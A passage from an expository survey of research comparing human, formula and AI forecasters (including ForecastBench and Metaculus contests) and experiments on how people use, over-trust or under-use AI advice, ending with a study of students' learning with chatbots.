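These results give some support to Anderson and Schooler's defence of forgetting. A person who has mostly forgotten last year's readings is less likely to confuse them with today's. An ordinary database does better than a person or a language model because it can overwrite the old value. A doctor who wants a patient's current dose should therefore look it up in the record rather than ask a model to find it in a long conversation.

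## Forecasting contests and other records of human and machine judgment

A language model's skill at solving disguised puzzles may not match its skill at predicting elections. Researchers can test the latter by collecting predictions about real events and scoring them once the outcomes are known. Psychologists did this with people and simple formulas decades before language models existed.

### Formulas against clinicians

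In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared predictions that experts made by studying a person's test scores and history with predictions that a clerk could make by putting the facts into a fixed formula. He found about 20 studies that had tried both, on questions such as who would succeed in training and who would break parole. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the experts.

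In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies that compared experts' judgments with those made by formulas. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were clearly more accurate than the experts in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and clearly less accurate in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. Experienced experts did no better against the formulas than beginners did.

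Noise explains part of this. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who judged from a personality test whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgments, and the formulas were usually more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Such a formula keeps the clinician's biases but always gives the same answer for the same test results.

Meehl knew that formulas leave things out. If a formula gives a man a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema on Friday, anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it. The experts in these studies were free to use whatever they had noticed, but on average they still did worse than the formulas, probably because they saw such exceptions more often than they occurred.

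### Judges and bail

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared a program with judges in New York City, who decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. State law required the judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court. The program learned from several hundred thousand past cases. Judges had released almost half of the 1 per cent of defendants whom the program rated riskiest, and 56 per cent of those released failed to appear.

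The records include outcomes only for defendants whom the judges released, since a defendant in jail can't miss a court date. Judges may have noticed something in the courtroom that led them to jail some people who looked safe from their files. The program would wrongly rate those people as safe, and no one could detect the mistake from the records.

Kleinberg and colleagues got around this by using the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random, and that some judges are much more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes they know, and let the program pick ten more to jail. They compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. In comparisons like this, fewer of the program's 80 failed to appear.

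Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that the program could cut crime, including missed court dates, by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing crime. These estimates depend on further assumptions about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, and come from a simulation in which no judge saw the program's advice. Judges may also care about things the program didn't predict, such as whether a defendant will lose a job, so a program can predict better than a judge without making better decisions.

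### Level with the superforecasters

Formulas like these handle one type of case, for which somebody has already collected hundreds of outcomes, whereas language models can attempt almost any question. ForecastBench, a standing contest for AI systems, sets 500 new yes-or-no questions every two weeks. According to *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025), a program generates half of them, the dataset questions, by putting regularly published figures into templates. One asked whether riots in the Philippines would exceed their recent average. The other half, the market questions, come from websites where people bet on events or forecast them. One of these asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

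The human standard comes from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. They answered in July 2024, and today's AI systems answer different questions, which may be easier or harder. ForecastBench therefore adjusts the Brier score for difficulty. If p is the forecast, m is the market's probability on the day the forecast is due, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the adjusted score on a market question is

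(p − y)² − (m − y)².

Suppose the market price implies a 70 per cent chance of an event and a forecaster says 80. If the event happens, the forecaster's squared error minus the market's is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05, which is better than the market. If it doesn't, the score is 0.64 − 0.49 = 0.15, which is worse. Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates each one's difficulty from the scores of everyone who answered it, adjusting for how well those forecasters did on other questions.

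In October 2025 the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081 (lower is better). Bastani and his co-authors extrapolated past progress linearly and expected the models to catch up in November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028.

It happened slightly sooner. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, statistical tests could no longer distinguish several systems from the superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, about 41 per cent of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.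 Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no identified system had done before.

A high p-value means the test found no clear difference, which is weaker than evidence of no difference. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, said the results were more consistent with equal performance than with an AI lead. It also warned that the comparison becomes less reliable over time because the human forecasts date from 2024.

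### Live contests

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Metaculus, a forecasting website, holds this contest every season, and people and machines answer the same questions before the outcomes are known. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants. Entrants predicted, among other things, the price of Brent crude and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Forecasters earned the most points by being close to the right answer for the longest time.

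In the spring cup, people took the first two places and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that a cup has about fifty questions and that luck matters a good deal. With so few questions and so many entrants, any winner is probably lucky as well as good. The human entrants also may not be the world's best forecasters.

Metaculus runs a stricter comparison, called FutureEval, between ten professional forecasters and ten bots. As Metaculus describes it, the professionals have three days for each question and can discuss it with one another. The bots answer in the last hour and a half without seeing the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus selects the bots by their results on other questions, so none can get into the team by being lucky on the ones that count. For a yes-or-no question the score is

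100 × ln(b ÷ h),

where b and h are the probabilities that the bot team and the human team gave to what actually happened. If the bots said 80 per cent and the professionals 84, the score is about −4.9.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
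| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In the second quarter of 2025, the professional forecasters' lead over the bots was equivalent to giving the true outcome a probability of 80 per cent when the bots gave it about 65. By summer 2026, the lead had shrunk to the equivalent of 80.2 per cent against 80. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap. That p-value and the size of the gap imply a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so one team could still be several points better than the other. People did a little better in the individual ranking, where four of the ten professionals beat every bot and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

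### A human record from 2024

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the July claim in *Not So Fast*, arguing that ForecastBench compares AI systems that keep improving with a single set of human forecasts from two years earlier. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. Normally they discuss questions and revise their forecasts as news comes in, and experiments have found that teams beat individuals. The company's earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, adds that the superforecasters had to answer many questions under severe time pressure. About eight people answered each question, whereas a basic client job involves at least 16.

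Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the complaint is reasonable. The difficulty adjustment can correct for different questions, but not for how much better the same people would have done with colleagues and more time.

FutureEval addresses much of the complaint because its professionals forecast alongside the bots and can discuss each question. It also includes numerical and multiple-choice questions, which ForecastBench lacks. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's statement that its professionals had been winning "by a large margin", which was true up to the middle of 2025. The best bots of 2026 have come about as close to the professionals as ForecastBench suggested. FutureEval doesn't show how they would do against a full team of superforecasters who revise their forecasts for months. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters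 for autumn 2026.

### Copying the market price

ForecastBench's main leaderboard lets AI systems see the market's probability from ten days before their forecasts are due. Prediction markets are accurate, so a system can score well by copying that probability. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 nearly did so. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market probabilities in its prompts, and it submitted the market's number unchanged on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment objected that nobody had checked whether the leading systems of 2026 did the same.

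A pseudonymous analyst then checked. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out how a forecaster would score by copying the price every time. ForecastBench publishes its results on an index, which for market questions is

100 × (1 − √(a + C)),

where a is a forecaster's average adjusted score and C is the market's average squared error over all the questions. Always answering 50 per cent scores 50. Copying the price in the prompt scores 70.9, and copying the live price on the due date would score 72.3. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, so copying alone can't explain either result.

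The charge does fit most other systems. ForecastBench runs its own models on the same questions with and without the market price. They scored 51.5 without it, hardly better than tossing a coin, and 68.1 with it, which is still lower than they would have scored by submitting the price unchanged. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market. The superforecasters also had the price, and one of them wrote that a market price of 36 per cent seemed about right.

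No entry was demonstrably better than the market after Dominus corrected for running 527 tests. About 90 entries might be neither better nor worse than the market, and chance alone would make about two of those look better. Two did, Cassi's system and the superforecasters. Dominus argues that both still deserve attention because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is fair for the superforecasters, who were always the human standard, but less convincing for Cassi's system, because the Forecasting Research Institute singled it out for a high score that probably came from many of the same questions.

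Dominus also found that the index can't track progress over time. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, even though their forecasts hadn't changed. Their adjusted score stayed at −0.0173, but C rose from about 0.056 to 0.077 as harder questions entered the pool. The rise in C affects everyone on the leaderboard, so it doesn't explain how Cassi's system overtook the superforecasters.

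Other comparisons with markets have had mixed results. The Financial Times tested an AI system on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. Good Judgment reports that the system only matched the market and relied heavily on market-based trackers, while superforecasters did better. Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters were certain of a cut, while the market put the probability at a little over 90 per cent. The Fed did cut rates, but one correct forecast is little evidence that certainty was justified. During the 2026 football World Cup, The Scientist's *AI and Humans Duel to Predict World Cup Outcomes* reported interim results with AI systems ahead of ordinary fans and both behind the betting odds.

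A system that only copied market prices could not make money by betting against them. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch bets where its AI system disagrees with the market, and that its $100,000 portfolio had grown by 6 per cent since June. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. This result is known because it is the sixth-best return in the history of the betting site Kalshi, and many people with equally good systems may have lost their money.

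### Where the accuracy comes from

The leading systems work through a question in several steps rather than simply putting it to a chat assistant. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries for each, and discards old or irrelevant results. Several language models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning before producing the final probability.

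The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with Preseen, considers speed machines' main advantage. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he estimates that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and Vatican newsletters for another. People fall back on intuition when looking up every relevant base rate would take too long, but a machine can look up nearly all of them. A language model can also read that the man in Meehl's example has broken his leg, which a formula could not.

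Professional forecasters can go wrong by neglecting the usual course of events. Asked whether Elon Musk would attend the 2025 Super Bowl, the professionals gave a probability of 78 per cent and the bots gave 20. He didn't attend. Metaculus attributes the professionals' error to his attendance in the two previous years and his association with Donald Trump, while the bots gave more weight to the absence of any announced plan. A single question can't show that machines judge such evidence better, and the professionals still outscored the bots in every quarter that FutureEval covered in 2024 and 2025.

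Combining forecasts reduces noise, but adding weak forecasters also brings in their biases, which averaging can't remove. In the spring contest, a team of two bots beat the best single bot, and larger teams did about equally well up to ten members, then got worse. In the summer contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, compared with −0.26 for the top ten.

Metaculus also ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned, and the bot that reasoned more scored higher in every pair. With GPT-5.1, the average score rose from 4.6 to 11.3. But Kraishan found no reduction in bias from longer thinking. This may be because the managers' dilemmas in his study gave the models nothing to look up, while the Metaculus bots had news reports to work through.

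The software around the model also seems to matter more than it used to. In the second quarter of 2025, a bot that gave one standard prompt to OpenAI's o3 came second out of 96. By spring 2026, the best bot of that simple kind came eighteenth out of 173. But a good system can still be inexpensive. Jeffrey Liang, whose bot won the September cup, told reporters he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four companies that had raised more than $15 million between them.

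Machines can also practise by forecasting the same past event repeatedly. A developer can give a system only the news available before the event, see what it predicts, change the instructions and run it again. People can't practise this way, because someone who knows how an election ended can't forget the result. The method is reliable only if the model didn't learn the outcome in training.

### Questions without quick answers

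Contests need questions that have a clear answer within months so that they can be scored. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes several other kinds of question and says nobody has yet shown that AI systems' success carries over to them. One kind is conditional questions, such as how likely a recession is if the opposition wins the next election. About a year before that article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

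Even a correct conditional forecast may not tell a voter what to do. Suppose the economy has an even chance of being in a slump at the time of the election. The opposition wins 80 per cent of the time in a slump and 40 per cent otherwise. A recession follows 40 per cent of slumps and 10 per cent of good years, whoever wins. The chance of a recession after an opposition victory is then

(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 30 per cent.

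The same calculation for a government victory gives 17.5 per cent. Both forecasts are right, but electing the opposition does nothing to cause a recession. A voter needs to know what the election would change, and nobody can rerun an election to find out. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore testing AI systems on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

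Long-range forecasts are even harder to check because capable AI forecasters have not existed for long enough. Forecasts about AI itself have a poor record. Astral Codex Ten says that both people and machines have underestimated AI progress year after year, perhaps because they extrapolate from past trends that are a bad guide to it. Some experts reply that these errors all have the same cause, so they should count as a single surprise.

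Forecasting also requires deciding what to ask. Good Judgment found in trials that language models wrote ambiguous questions, assumed that data existed when it didn't, and missed the political context that made a question useful. The company has an interest in keeping this work for humans, and the trials predate the newest models, but no contest measures skill at writing questions.

Accurate forecasts improve people's beliefs, the epistemic part of rationality, and they are now cheap. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. But de Neufville points out that a probability alone is of little use to people who have to act, because they also need to know why the event is likely and what would make it less likely. A minister who learns that a strike is 70 per cent likely still has to find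 out whether a pay rise would prevent it and decide whether the rise is worth the money.

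## Experiments in which people reason with AI

A machine that forecasts or diagnoses well helps a person only if the person takes its advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on this. In October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, all about generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

On average, people with AI did better than people without it by 0.53 standard deviations (Hedges' g). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70 per cent of people working alone. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did on average 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

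The same researchers' 2024 review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, covered 106 experiments published between 2020 and the middle of 2023. It found a similar pattern, with a gain of 0.64 over people alone and a shortfall of 0.23 against either the person or the AI, whichever did better alone. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cautioned that many of these experiments used simple programs that sort cases into categories, so the figures might not apply to current systems. The new figures come almost entirely from different studies, so the pattern isn't limited to the older programs. The new shortfall looks larger, but the margins of error overlap, and it falls to 0.20 when eight experiments with unusual results are excluded.

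### What went with better results

People gained more from AI on tasks where the AI alone was better than they were. These were mostly decisions, where people choose from a fixed set of options, rather than creative tasks. The 2024 review found that when people were better than the AI, the two together beat people alone by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the two together fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. If that pattern holds, better AI will help people more, but people and AI together will less often outperform both people alone and the AI alone.

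Results were also better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 review had little evidence on this, because only three of its experiments divided the work in advance. People gained more when the AI explained its answers, although explanations had made no clear difference in the earlier review.

Neither finding shows what caused the improvement. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features one at a time, without correcting for the number of tests, and the features often occur together. For instance, an experiment that divides the work may also have more skilled participants, and workers hired through online task sites gained less from AI than others did. Results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular job. Small experiments tended to report larger gains, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished, although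 a statistical check for missing studies found none.

AI agents did most of the review. They screened 15,495 records, selected 2,403 for full reading, and extracted the numbers from the 420 papers that qualified. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had a model from another company check 30 more. That model's decisions matched 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of the decisions after full reading, and it found no wrong averages or sample sizes. The check was so small that if one paper in twenty contained an error, a sample of 30 would still contain no errors about a fifth of the time. But the errors would have to be strongly biased in one direction to produce the overall pattern, and the same pattern appeared in the 2024 review, which people did by hand.

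### Good advice refused and bad advice taken

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), Cabrera and colleagues asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. People were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with AI advice, while the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time.

Suppose a woman judges 100 reviews with this AI, which is right about 73 of them and wrong about 27. There are only two possible answers, so she gets a review right by rejecting wrong advice and gets it wrong by rejecting correct advice. If she rejects 10 correct pieces of advice and 6 wrong ones, her score is

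73 − 10 + 6 = 69.

The rejection counts are hypothetical, but anyone who scores 69 must have rejected four more correct pieces of advice than wrong ones. She rejected 10 correct pieces, which researchers call under-reliance, and accepted 21 wrong ones, which they call over-reliance. She did better than chance, since rejecting 16 pieces at random would have given her a score of about 66. But she could beat the AI only if more than half of her rejections were right, and only 6 of the 16 were.

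There was room for improvement. If the person and the AI make mistakes independently, both are wrong on about 12 per cent of the reviews (0.45 × 0.27). Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would therefore score about 88 per cent.

When the same researchers asked people to identify birds, people scored 81 per cent alone, the AI 73, and the two together 90, close to the limit of about 95 given by the same calculation. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* suggests that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That seems plausible, since a person who spots fake reviews little better than chance has little basis for judging who is right when the AI disagrees.

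In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. People answered once alone and again after talking to a language model from 2023, which they knew was usually but not always right. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 per cent, still below the model's own 75 per cent.

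The model was wrong on 192 of the 768 questions, and people still answered 72 of those correctly, more than a third. But their overall score was 71 per cent, so they must have got about 103 questions wrong that the model had got right. Because they rejected its correct advice more often than they corrected its mistakes, they would have scored higher by copying its answers.

Experts can also make too little use of AI. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 American doctors diagnosed written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those with only their usual resources scored 74, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

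### Advice that was wrong on purpose

Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 participants to test how people treat bad advice from AI, reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. Most could consult a chat assistant that ran on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the correct answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to others. The assistant sounded confident and gave a short explanation whether its answer was right or wrong.

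In the first experiment, people without the assistant got 45.8 per cent of the questions right. People with the assistant scored 71.0 per cent when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5 per cent when it was set to give faulty ones. These are a gain of about 25 percentage points and a loss of about 14, which Shaw and Nave round to 15 in their summary.

People consulted the assistant on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed its advice 93 per cent of the time if it was correct and 80 per cent of the time if it was faulty. These rates account for nearly all of the effect. Assume that people who didn't ask did as well as people without an assistant, and that everyone who rejected faulty advice found the right answer. Expected accuracy with a faulty assistant is then

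0.53 × 0.20 + 0.47 × 0.46 ≈ 0.32,

which is almost exactly what Shaw and Nave observed. The same calculation for a correct assistant gives 71 per cent.

Access to the assistant also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 per cent, even though about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. People who happened to get more faulty answers were not reliably less confident. Someone who judged the assistant by how confident they felt afterwards would therefore not have noticed how often it was wrong.

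Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands a definite task to a tool but still judges the result. Across the three experiments, people who consulted a faulty assistant adopted its answer 73 per cent of the time, and Shaw and Nave count all of these cases as surrender. About 20 per cent of the time, people rejected the answer and found the right one, which Shaw and Nave count as offloading. In the remaining 7 per cent, people rejected the answer but still got the question wrong.

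Counting every accepted answer as surrender probably overstates how often it happens. Without help, people got more than half of these questions wrong, often because they thought of the same tempting answer the assistant gave, so some who agreed with it may have reached that answer themselves. Others may have checked the explanation and found it convincing. The fall in accuracy from 46 to 32 per cent is better evidence of surrender, because it means that some people who would have solved the problem alone adopted a wrong answer instead.

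Following the assistant was not a bad policy overall, either. If it is correct a fraction q of the time and people treat it as they did in the first experiment, they do better with it than without it when

71.0q + 31.5(1 − q) > 45.8,

which means whenever q is above about 36 per cent. Even this assistant, which was wrong about half the time, raised average accuracy by about five points. Shaw and Nave themselves point out that deferring to a better system can be the best choice. What should worry users is that they followed faulty advice nearly as often as correct advice, so they would have had little protection on questions where the AI was usually wrong.

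### Time pressure, money and feedback

In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds for each question. In the third, some earned 20 cents and a chance to win $20 for each correct answer, and found out after each question whether they were right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The figures for correct and faulty advice include only people who used the assistant at least twice.

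| Condition | Without AI | Correct advice | Faulty advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 46.9 | 80.0 | 20.4 |
| 30 seconds per question | 32.6 | 71.3 | 12.1 |
| No money or feedback | 42.4 | 77.2 | 26.8 |
| Money and feedback | 64.2 | 84.8 | 40.6 |

Time pressure lowered accuracy in every condition. Even so, people in a hurry who got correct advice did much better than people working alone with no time limit. Time pressure did not clearly make people worse at telling correct advice from faulty advice, perhaps because they were already bad at it.

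Money and feedback helped more. People went from rejecting 20 per cent of faulty answers to rejecting 42 per cent, and from following 88 per cent of correct answers to following 92 per cent. They probably checked the assistant's answers more carefully. If they had only become more suspicious of it, they would have followed less of its correct advice too. They also couldn't have learned from feedback which questions it would get wrong, since that was random.

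But money and feedback also made people much better at solving the problems alone, so they had more to lose from bad advice. By the same calculation as before, regular users would gain from an assistant that was right more than 31 per cent of the time if they had neither money nor feedback, and more than 53 per cent of the time if they had both. The comparison is rough because the figures without AI include people who rarely used the assistant.

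Shaw and Nave always offered money and feedback together, so their results don't show which one helped. Recchia and colleagues found that, without feedback, telling people about a possible £6 bonus made no clear difference. But the bonus depended on whether an AI could improve by imitating how participants questioned it, so they may not have thought working harder was worthwhile.

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow faulty advice. Those who did better on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed hard thinking, were more likely to resist it. In the second experiment, people who hardly used the assistant were no more intelligent than regular users, but they trusted AI less and enjoyed hard thinking a little more. These are correlations from a single session with one kind of puzzle, and they don't show that people could learn to resist faulty advice by becoming more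 distrustful. Someone who trusted no advice would never be misled by a faulty answer, but would also lose the 25-point gain from correct ones.

### Learning when to trust an assistant

Outside the laboratory, people can get to know an adviser over months. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that most gave participants no chance to do this. The typical study lasted one session, had about 30 questions and no practice, and never told participants whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

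Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its answers. With both explanations and feedback, people and AI together did better than the better of the two alone by an estimated 0.30, but with explanations and no feedback they did worse by 0.31. Explanations without feedback may make wrong answers more convincing, as they may have done in Shaw and Nave's experiments.

The estimate of 0.30 comes from only 24 comparisons and is uncertain, with a margin of error from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so studies with feedback may also have differed from those without it in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback. They also note that feedback teaches little when it comes late or is unreliable. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a shadow was cancer, and a minister may never learn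 whether a rejected policy would have worked.

### Forecasting with an assistant

For *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant they could consult. One group's assistant was instructed to forecast like a superforecaster, and another's was instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had an older model that gave no probabilities.

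People who used either of the newer assistants made forecasts 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than the control group's. Without one question that had extreme results, the improvement was 41 per cent with the good assistant and 29 per cent with the bad one.

Advice designed to be bad helped a surprising amount. People may have benefited from talking the question through, from facts that the assistant supplied, or from having a specific number to argue with. Both assistants were also more capable models than the control group's, so even the bad one may have been a better source of information. The difference between 41 and 29 per cent suggests that good advice helps more, but it comes from an analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance.

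The trial also dates from a time when language models were much worse forecasters than they are now. The best 2026 systems are probably better judges than an ordinary person, so someone who adjusts their forecasts faces the same problem as the woman judging hotel reviews. *Programming Prescience* (2026) studied competitors in an AI forecasting tournament, who design how a bot does its research and reasoning and then evaluate the results, instead of making the forecasts themselves. This is a division of labour, which was associated with better results in the meta-analysis, but nobody has yet shown that it is why forecasting bots have improved.

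### Hearing both sides

Another idea is to have AI systems argue for opposing answers and let a person judge the debate. Its supporters hope that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one when an opponent can point out mistakes. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this on questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Judges who followed a debate were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people who had no help.

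Such trials often compare debate with a single AI adviser that has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Khan and colleagues found that judges did worse when these advisers were more capable, presumably because more capable advisers argued more persuasively for both true and false answers. Debate looks better against such an adviser than it would against an ordinary assistant, which recommends the answer it rates most likely and is usually right more than half the time.

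Recchia and colleagues had half of their 192 participants read AI-written arguments for both answers before questioning the model. These participants were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the others, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Neither group beat the model's own 75 per cent. The arguments did make people more accurate on questions that the model got wrong, and less inclined to move towards its answer. They also made the participants' stated probabilities slightly less accurate. Reading both sides seems to have made people more sceptical of the model in general, which helps only when the model is wrong.

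In a second experiment, participants could check a model's long answers online, and half of them also had research guidance from the same model. The guidance gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after doing research, even when the answers were wrong. This is discouraging because chat assistant users are usually advised to check sources, although the model dates from 2023.

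Other results are more favourable. In a 2025 study by Salman Rahman and colleagues, people judged disputed claims about Covid-19 about 10 per cent more accurately after an AI debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who questioned a language model about difficult topics did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed that experiment and found that, on factual questions, people who kept talking to the model after one exchange were less likely to be right. They suspect that successful participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy works well for people who know things the model doesn't, but it will help less as models learn more.

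### Thinking before the answer arrives

An assistant can also make people think before it gives them an answer. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of doing this with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. People who enjoyed hard thinking benefited most. Shaw and Nave found that people who enjoy hard thinking were already better at resisting faulty advice, so these designs may be least helpful to the people most likely to follow it.

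A more recent trial found no clear benefit from delaying the AI's opinion. In 2025 Selin Everett and colleagues had 70 clinicians diagnose difficult cases with a system that compared the clinician's opinion with the AI's and commented on where they disagreed. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 per cent and those who gave their own first scored 82, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups did better than clinicians with ordinary resources, who scored 75 per cent, while the AI alone scored 90. Comparing the two opinions seems to have worked better than letting doctors use a chatbot as they pleased, as Goh and colleagues had done, though the two trials used different cases and systems.

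Some AI assistants ask questions instead of giving answers. In 2023 Valdemar Danry and colleagues asked 204 people to judge whether short arguments were logically sound. The AI either explained what was wrong with an argument or turned the explanation into a question, such as whether one example is enough to prove a general rule. People spotted more bad arguments when the AI asked questions. Questions suit logical mistakes because people can recognise them once they know where to look. A question is less useful to someone who lacks a fact, such as whether two drugs interact.

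### Letting a formula combine the answers

In most of these experiments, the person sees the AI's advice and then has the final say. Researchers can instead collect the person's and the AI's answers independently and combine them with a formula. Berger and colleagues point out that synergy is well documented with this method.

Suppose a person and an AI both estimate a quantity without bias. The person's average squared error is 9 and the AI's is 4. If their errors are unrelated, the average of the two estimates has a squared error of

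(9 + 4) ÷ 4 = 3.25,

which is better than the AI alone, even though the person is much the weaker judge. If the person's squared error were 16, a simple average would have an error of 5, and adding the person would do harm. But giving the AI's estimate four times as much weight as the person's would bring the error down to 3.2. A weaker partner can therefore still help, as long as the formula gives them the right weight.

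Combining the two estimates by calculation means that people no longer decide when to overrule the machine, which they did badly in the other experiments. Meehl similarly found that formulas did at least as well as clinicians who were free to make exceptions. However, the calculation depends on the person's errors being unrelated to the AI's. Someone who has seen the AI's estimate tends to move towards it and repeat some of its errors, so an organisation that wants to combine the two has to get the person's estimate before showing them the AI's.

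## Studies of what people can still do without the AI

If an organisation asks people for their own estimate before showing them the AI's, it needs people who can still estimate well. Most experiments on working with AI don't test for this, because they measure results while the AI is available, and people may get better results with a tool without reasoning any better. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people did better on average when they used AI, but they point out that this doesn't show whether people learn or keep their skills.

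To see whether using AI has changed people, researchers have to take the AI away and compare them with similar people who didn't use it. If the users do worse, they may have lost a skill, which researchers call deskilling. They may also have missed the practice that taught the others, or become less willing to make an effort without help.

### Missed practice

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The researchers randomly assigned about fifty classes to three groups. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the students solved practice problems, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem resembled one they had practised. During practice, one group had only the textbook and their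 notes, another could ask a plain chatbot running on GPT-4, and the third had a tutoring version instructed to give hints instead of answers.

The table gives scores out of 100, calculated from the control group's averages and the estimated effect of each chatbot.

| Group | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutoring chatbot | 64.5 | 31.7 |

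Students with the plain chatbot had practice scores 48 per cent higher than the control group's and exam scores 17 per cent lower. All the exam scores were low, so the 17 per cent loss was only 5.4 points out of 100, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. The tutoring chatbot more than doubled practice scores but made no clear difference to exam scores.

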